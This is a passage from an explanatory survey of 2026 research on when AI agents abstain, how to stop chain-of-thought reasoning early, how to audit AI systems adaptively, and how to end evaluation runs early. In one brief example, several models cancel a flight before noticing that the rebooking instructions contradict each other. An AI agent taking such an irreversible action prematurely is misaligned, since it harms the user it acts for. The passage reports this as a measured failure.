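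According to the project page, the strongest baseline in the shopping tasks gave up on time in 26.7 percent of the cases that called for giving up, and within ten turns in 83.2 percent. In the terminal tasks, the highest on-time rate was 21.6 percent. Larger models were better at giving up eventually, but improved much less at giving up on time. Adding a short list of lessons from 20 earlier runs to the agent's instructions raised the on-time rate in the shopping tasks to 57.4 percent and the ten-turn rate to 100 percent.

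If every task in a test calls for abstaining, an agent that gives up on everything scores 100 percent. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act on one and abstain on the other. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. Always acting or always abstaining scores zero, and guessing scores at most 25 percent. Of 17 models available by May 2026, the best scored 59.5 percent on 263 pairs.

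When the reason to abstain emerged only during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had returned the information the agent needed. Some agents abstained too late. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before they detected that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

### Two gamblers watching a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. They often keep writing after they have found the answer, or use up their whole budget on a problem they can't solve. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, propose a rule, CES, that can end the reasoning early in both cases. It either commits to the current answer or abstains and passes the problem to a fallback.

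CES divides the chain of thought into chunks at the blank lines. After each chunk, it makes the model write down the answer it would give now. If the last k answers agree, the raw stability signal is k/8, up to a maximum of 1. CES smooths this signal by adding 30 percent of its new value to 70 percent of the previous smoothed value. Call the result s_t. A second, slower average follows it:

e_t = 0.05 s_t + 0.95 e_{t−1}.

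One gambler bets that the signal will be above its slow average, and the other that the signal will fall. Their results in round t are

- **commit:** φ_t = s_t − e_t;
- **abstain:** φ_t = 1 if the signal fell, −1 if it rose and 0 if it stayed the same.

Each gambler starts with wealth 1, and each chunk multiplies her wealth by 1 + λ_t φ_t. Her bet λ_t is the sum of her past results divided by one plus the sum of their squares, limited to between 0 and ½. The bet is predictable because it uses only earlier chunks, and the upper limit keeps her wealth from going negative.

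The null hypothesis for each gambler is that, given the past, her next result is at most zero on average. If this holds, her wealth reaches 1/α with probability at most α, by Ville's inequality. CES commits if the first gambler reaches her threshold before the second reaches hers, and abstains if the second gets there before the first. If neither does, the model uses its full budget and gives its final answer.

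Suppose the model writes the same answer after every chunk, and the slow average starts at the signal's first value. The commit gambler then reaches 10 at the fifteenth chunk with α = 0.1, and 100 at the twenty-seventh with α = 0.01. If the model instead changes its answer after every chunk, the signal stays at 1/8, neither gambler wins anything, and the model runs to the end of its budget, even though we would want it to abstain.

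### The comparison with calibrated thresholds

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) presents the main competing method, which stops the model when a confidence signal crosses one of two thresholds. If the signal rises above the upper threshold, the model commits to an answer. The lower threshold rises as the model writes, so the model must also stop if its confidence doesn't increase fast enough. The operator sets both thresholds using validation questions with known answers.

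Lee and colleagues compared the methods on three models and four mathematics datasets, with 40 random splits of the data. In each split, the rival method had 50 validation examples and CES had none. They also tried two other signals, confidence (based on the probabilities of the words in the reasoning) and answer entropy (how uncertain the model is about the first piece of its answer). The table gives the methods' average accuracy when they use at most 40 percent of the tokens (the word fragments a model writes) in a full run.

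| Method and signal | Commit only | Commit or abstain |
|---|---|---|
| CES, stability | 49.1% | 51.7% |
| Conformal Thinking, stability | 48.5% | 39.7% |
| CES, answer entropy | – | 35.8% |
| Conformal Thinking, answer entropy | 45.3% | 39.8% |
| CES, confidence | – | 24.5% |
| Conformal Thinking, confidence | 36.3% | 28.0% |

A full run has an accuracy of 72.6 percent. With the stability signal and both exits active, CES is 12 percentage points more accurate than the rival method, but with only the commit exit the lead is 0.6 points. Most of the 12-point lead therefore comes from abstention, which lowers the rival's accuracy and slightly raises that of CES. With the other two signals, CES does worse than the rival. Lee and colleagues explain that these signals level off once the reasoning is on track, so they no longer rise above their own average and the commit gambler wins nothing.

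The figures are the best points from a sweep over α for CES and over the permitted risk for the competing method. CES needs no labelled data to run, but someone who wants to use at most 40 percent of the tokens still has to find the α that achieves this. The intermediate answers also use 45 to 85 percent as many tokens as the reasoning, and the comparison includes these tokens up to the point of stopping.

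### Drift in a signal and wrong answers

CES limits false alarms about drift in the stability signal. Lee and colleagues state that this doesn't limit the probability of a wrong answer, although their conclusion describes the null hypothesis more loosely as the claim that stopping is unsafe. To turn this into a guarantee about wrong answers, we would have to assume that the signal satisfies the null hypothesis whenever the answer is wrong. CES would then commit on at most a share α of the problems the model gets wrong.

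The assumption fails when a model settles on a wrong answer. If it misreads the question in the first chunk and repeats the resulting answer, the signal rises exactly as it would for a correct answer, and CES commits at the same chunk.

Lee and colleagues measured how often CES committed to a wrong answer when the full run would have produced the right one. This happened in 26 percent of all runs at α = 0.1 and in 13 percent at α = 0.01. Lowering α reduces these errors, but α can't be read as an error rate.

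The guarantee about the signal also has a problem. After eight identical answers in the example above, the smoothed signal is 0.73 and the slow average is 0.22. Even if the model changes its answer at the next chunk, smoothing keeps the signal at 0.55, so the commit gambler is certain to win her next bet. The null hypothesis, under which she can't expect to win, is therefore false at that chunk whatever the model writes.

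Lee and colleagues recognise that the slow average lags behind the signal, and they prove a weaker bound for this case. The probability of reaching the threshold is at most αc, where c is an upper limit on the gambler's expected final wealth. Their estimates of c for the commit gambler range from 158 to 1,118, so at α = 0.01 the bound is between 1.6 and 11, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. For the abstain gambler, the estimate of c is below 1 in eight of the 12 combinations of model and dataset but above 100 in two.

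Guaranteeing a limit on wrong answers requires either labelled examples or an assumption about how the model's output relates to the truth, however good the stopping signal is. A rule that uses only the output would stop a given chain of thought at the same point under every possible answer key, including keys that make its answer wrong.

### Guarantees that use labelled examples

Conformal Thinking takes the first approach. For each possible threshold, it runs the whole stopping rule on the validation questions and counts how often the rule stops early with a wrong answer. It then adds a correction for the limited number of questions and chooses among the thresholds whose corrected risk is at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of validation questions, the true risk is at most ε. Checking the signal after every chunk does not invalidate this guarantee, because the method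 counts each question once, using the answer at which the rule stopped.

The correction is large for small samples. With Hoeffding's inequality, 50 questions and δ = 10 percent, it is 15 percentage points, so even a threshold with no validation errors could not meet a 5 percent limit. The proof also assumes that the risk moves in only one direction as the threshold increases, and that new questions come from the same distribution as the validation questions.

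Wang and colleagues tested their corrected thresholds on changed distributions. The thresholds stayed within the target when moved between competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, but moving from short chains of thought to long ones caused problems for the lower threshold. When Lee and colleagues moved thresholds from one model and dataset to the others, strict targets were often impossible to calibrate, and looser ones produced thresholds that were too cautious. Their method mostly wasted tokens in these tests, but its theory does not rule out more errors than promised.

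Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, let the model finish within a fixed budget and decide only whether to submit its answer. They score an answer by the average surprise of the least expected tenth of its tokens. For example, with 199 calibration problems and a 5 percent limit on wrong submissions, the operator takes the tenth-lowest score among the wrong calibration answers and submits only answers with a lower score. A wrong answer to a new problem is then submitted only if it is among the ten lowest-scoring wrong answers of all 200 problems. If the new problem is equally likely to take any place among the 200, the probability of this is at most 10/200, or 5 percent.

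In one test on olympiad mathematics, with wrong submissions limited to 6.5 percent of all problems, the method reduced them from 30.3 to 5.8 percent. It submitted correct answers to 16.6 percent of the problems, so about a quarter of its submitted answers were wrong. The limit allows this because it is a share of all problems, including those the method left unanswered.

### Auditing a system with tests chosen along the way

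Evaluators can get labels, but labels may be expensive, so they often look for weak spots and choose each test in light of the last. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, set out what such a search can prove. They use two null hypotheses:

- **The model's:** the system reaches a target accuracy q on every subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of the questions.
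- **The auditor's:** within a budget of m tests, the auditor's strategy will find a subgroup below the target, and from then on it will choose only such subgroups.

In each round, the auditor chooses a subgroup using only past results, draws a random question from it and scores the model's answer. Under the null hypothesis, the model answers correctly with probability at least q whichever subgroup the auditor chose, so a likelihood ratio is a valid bet. For q = 0.85 and an alternative of 0.75, a correct answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.88 and a wrong one by 1.67. In a subgroup where the model is right 40 percent of the time, the auditor needs about 12 questions to reach a wealth of 20.

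A real auditor first has to find such a subgroup. In the experiments, small neural networks predict from a question's text whether the system will answer it correctly, and the auditor retrains them after each test. If the 5 percent of questions with the lowest predicted accuracy fall below the target, the auditor draws from them. Otherwise it explores the less promising half of the questions. The most powerful version of the test also estimates the failure rate as it goes and divides the betting money among gamblers who start at different rounds, so that losses during the search don't use up all the money.

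Zhou and colleagues tried this on 448 science questions, with scores simulated so that the system was weak in chemistry. The adaptive auditor found the weakness more often than auditors with a fixed plan. An auditor given the location of the weakness needed only 15 to 25 tests. They then tested a real system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers on 88 percent of 2,268 items, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor came to concentrate on the weak categories without access to the items' category labels.

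The model's null hypothesis is strict because "every subgroup" includes groups that nobody would think of defining. If a system always gives the same answer to the same question, its failures can form a subgroup. With q = 85 percent and ε = 5 percent, the hypothesis is then false if the system gets more than 0.75 percent of all questions wrong. It was false from the start for the clinical notes, since a subgroup containing 5 percent of the items could consist entirely of disagreements. The auditor adds a way to predict where the failures are.

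The experiment on science questions also departs from the theory. The guarantee requires a random draw from a subgroup of at least 5 percent, but according to the experiment's detailed description, the auditor usually takes the single question with the worst prediction. The runs without a weakness couldn't reveal any harm from this departure, because the system's simulated accuracy was above the target in every category.

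Passing an audit is weaker evidence than failing one. Zhou and colleagues prove that before round m no valid test of the auditor's hypothesis can have more power than its false alarm rate, because the auditor might still find a weakness. From round m on, they test the simpler claim that every subgroup the auditor chooses is below the target. Rejecting this claim shows only that at least one chosen subgroup was at or above the target. Auditors with a fixed plan often "passed" systems that had a real weakness. If the strategy is certain to eventually find a weakness whenever one exists, the two hypotheses become opposites as the budget grows without limit, but an evaluator can't use this result to decide whether 40 tests are enough.

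### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Other evaluators want to estimate how often a model succeeds rather than test a particular claim. They usually run every task a fixed number of times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, a tool that stops the runs earlier when possible. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method, which uses a Bayesian model to combine results from repeated runs of many tasks.

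By default, optstop stops testing a group of tasks when the 97 percent credible interval for the average success rate is less than 5 percentage points wide. It can also stop when the interval has almost stopped narrowing, and an evaluation that ends this way may never reach the precision the evaluator asked for. More data would still narrow the interval slowly, so AISI's *Optimal stopping* overstates the case for this second rule when it says that more data would add no information.

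Pilditch tested optstop with pass-or-fail, graded and continuous scores, each at three levels of performance. Each of the nine settings had about 2,000 planned trials. Pilditch ran all of them and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped between 57 and 97 percent of the trials. The scores at that point differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. This comparison shows how well the shortened run predicts the full one, but the full-run score may itself differ from the model's true success rate.

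The guarantee is about the interval's width. An anytime-valid interval would contain the true rate when testing stops with the stated probability, whatever that rate is. Pilditch relies instead on the Bayesian argument that the stopping rule is irrelevant, which ensures the stated coverage only on average over the prior. In one of his simulations, nominal 94 percent intervals contained the true value about 80 percent of the time. He also notes that the argument doesn't strictly apply to the estimates for single tasks, because their prior changes with the data.

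Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is much safer than stopping when the result is significant, because the width depends mainly on the number of trials. But it also depends on the results, and the interval narrows fastest when the model has never succeeded. In a simpler version with a uniform prior and no grouping by task, the 97 percent interval after 68 straight failures runs from zero to just under 5 percent, and the evaluation would stop. A model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts has a 71 percent chance of failing its first 68.

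That is a serious gap if a single success would reveal a dangerous ability. Optstop therefore multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the limit when estimated success is below 1 percent. In the simpler version, this raises the number of failures needed before stopping to 348 and lowers the chance of missing the ability to 17 percent.

Anytime-valid intervals would require more trials. For independent trials and a success rate near 50 percent, an ordinary 95 percent interval is 5 points wide after about 1,540 trials. The normal mixture from the section on confidence sequences, tuned to the right sample size, needs about 3,700 to reach the same width, which is more than the number planned for any of the nine settings.
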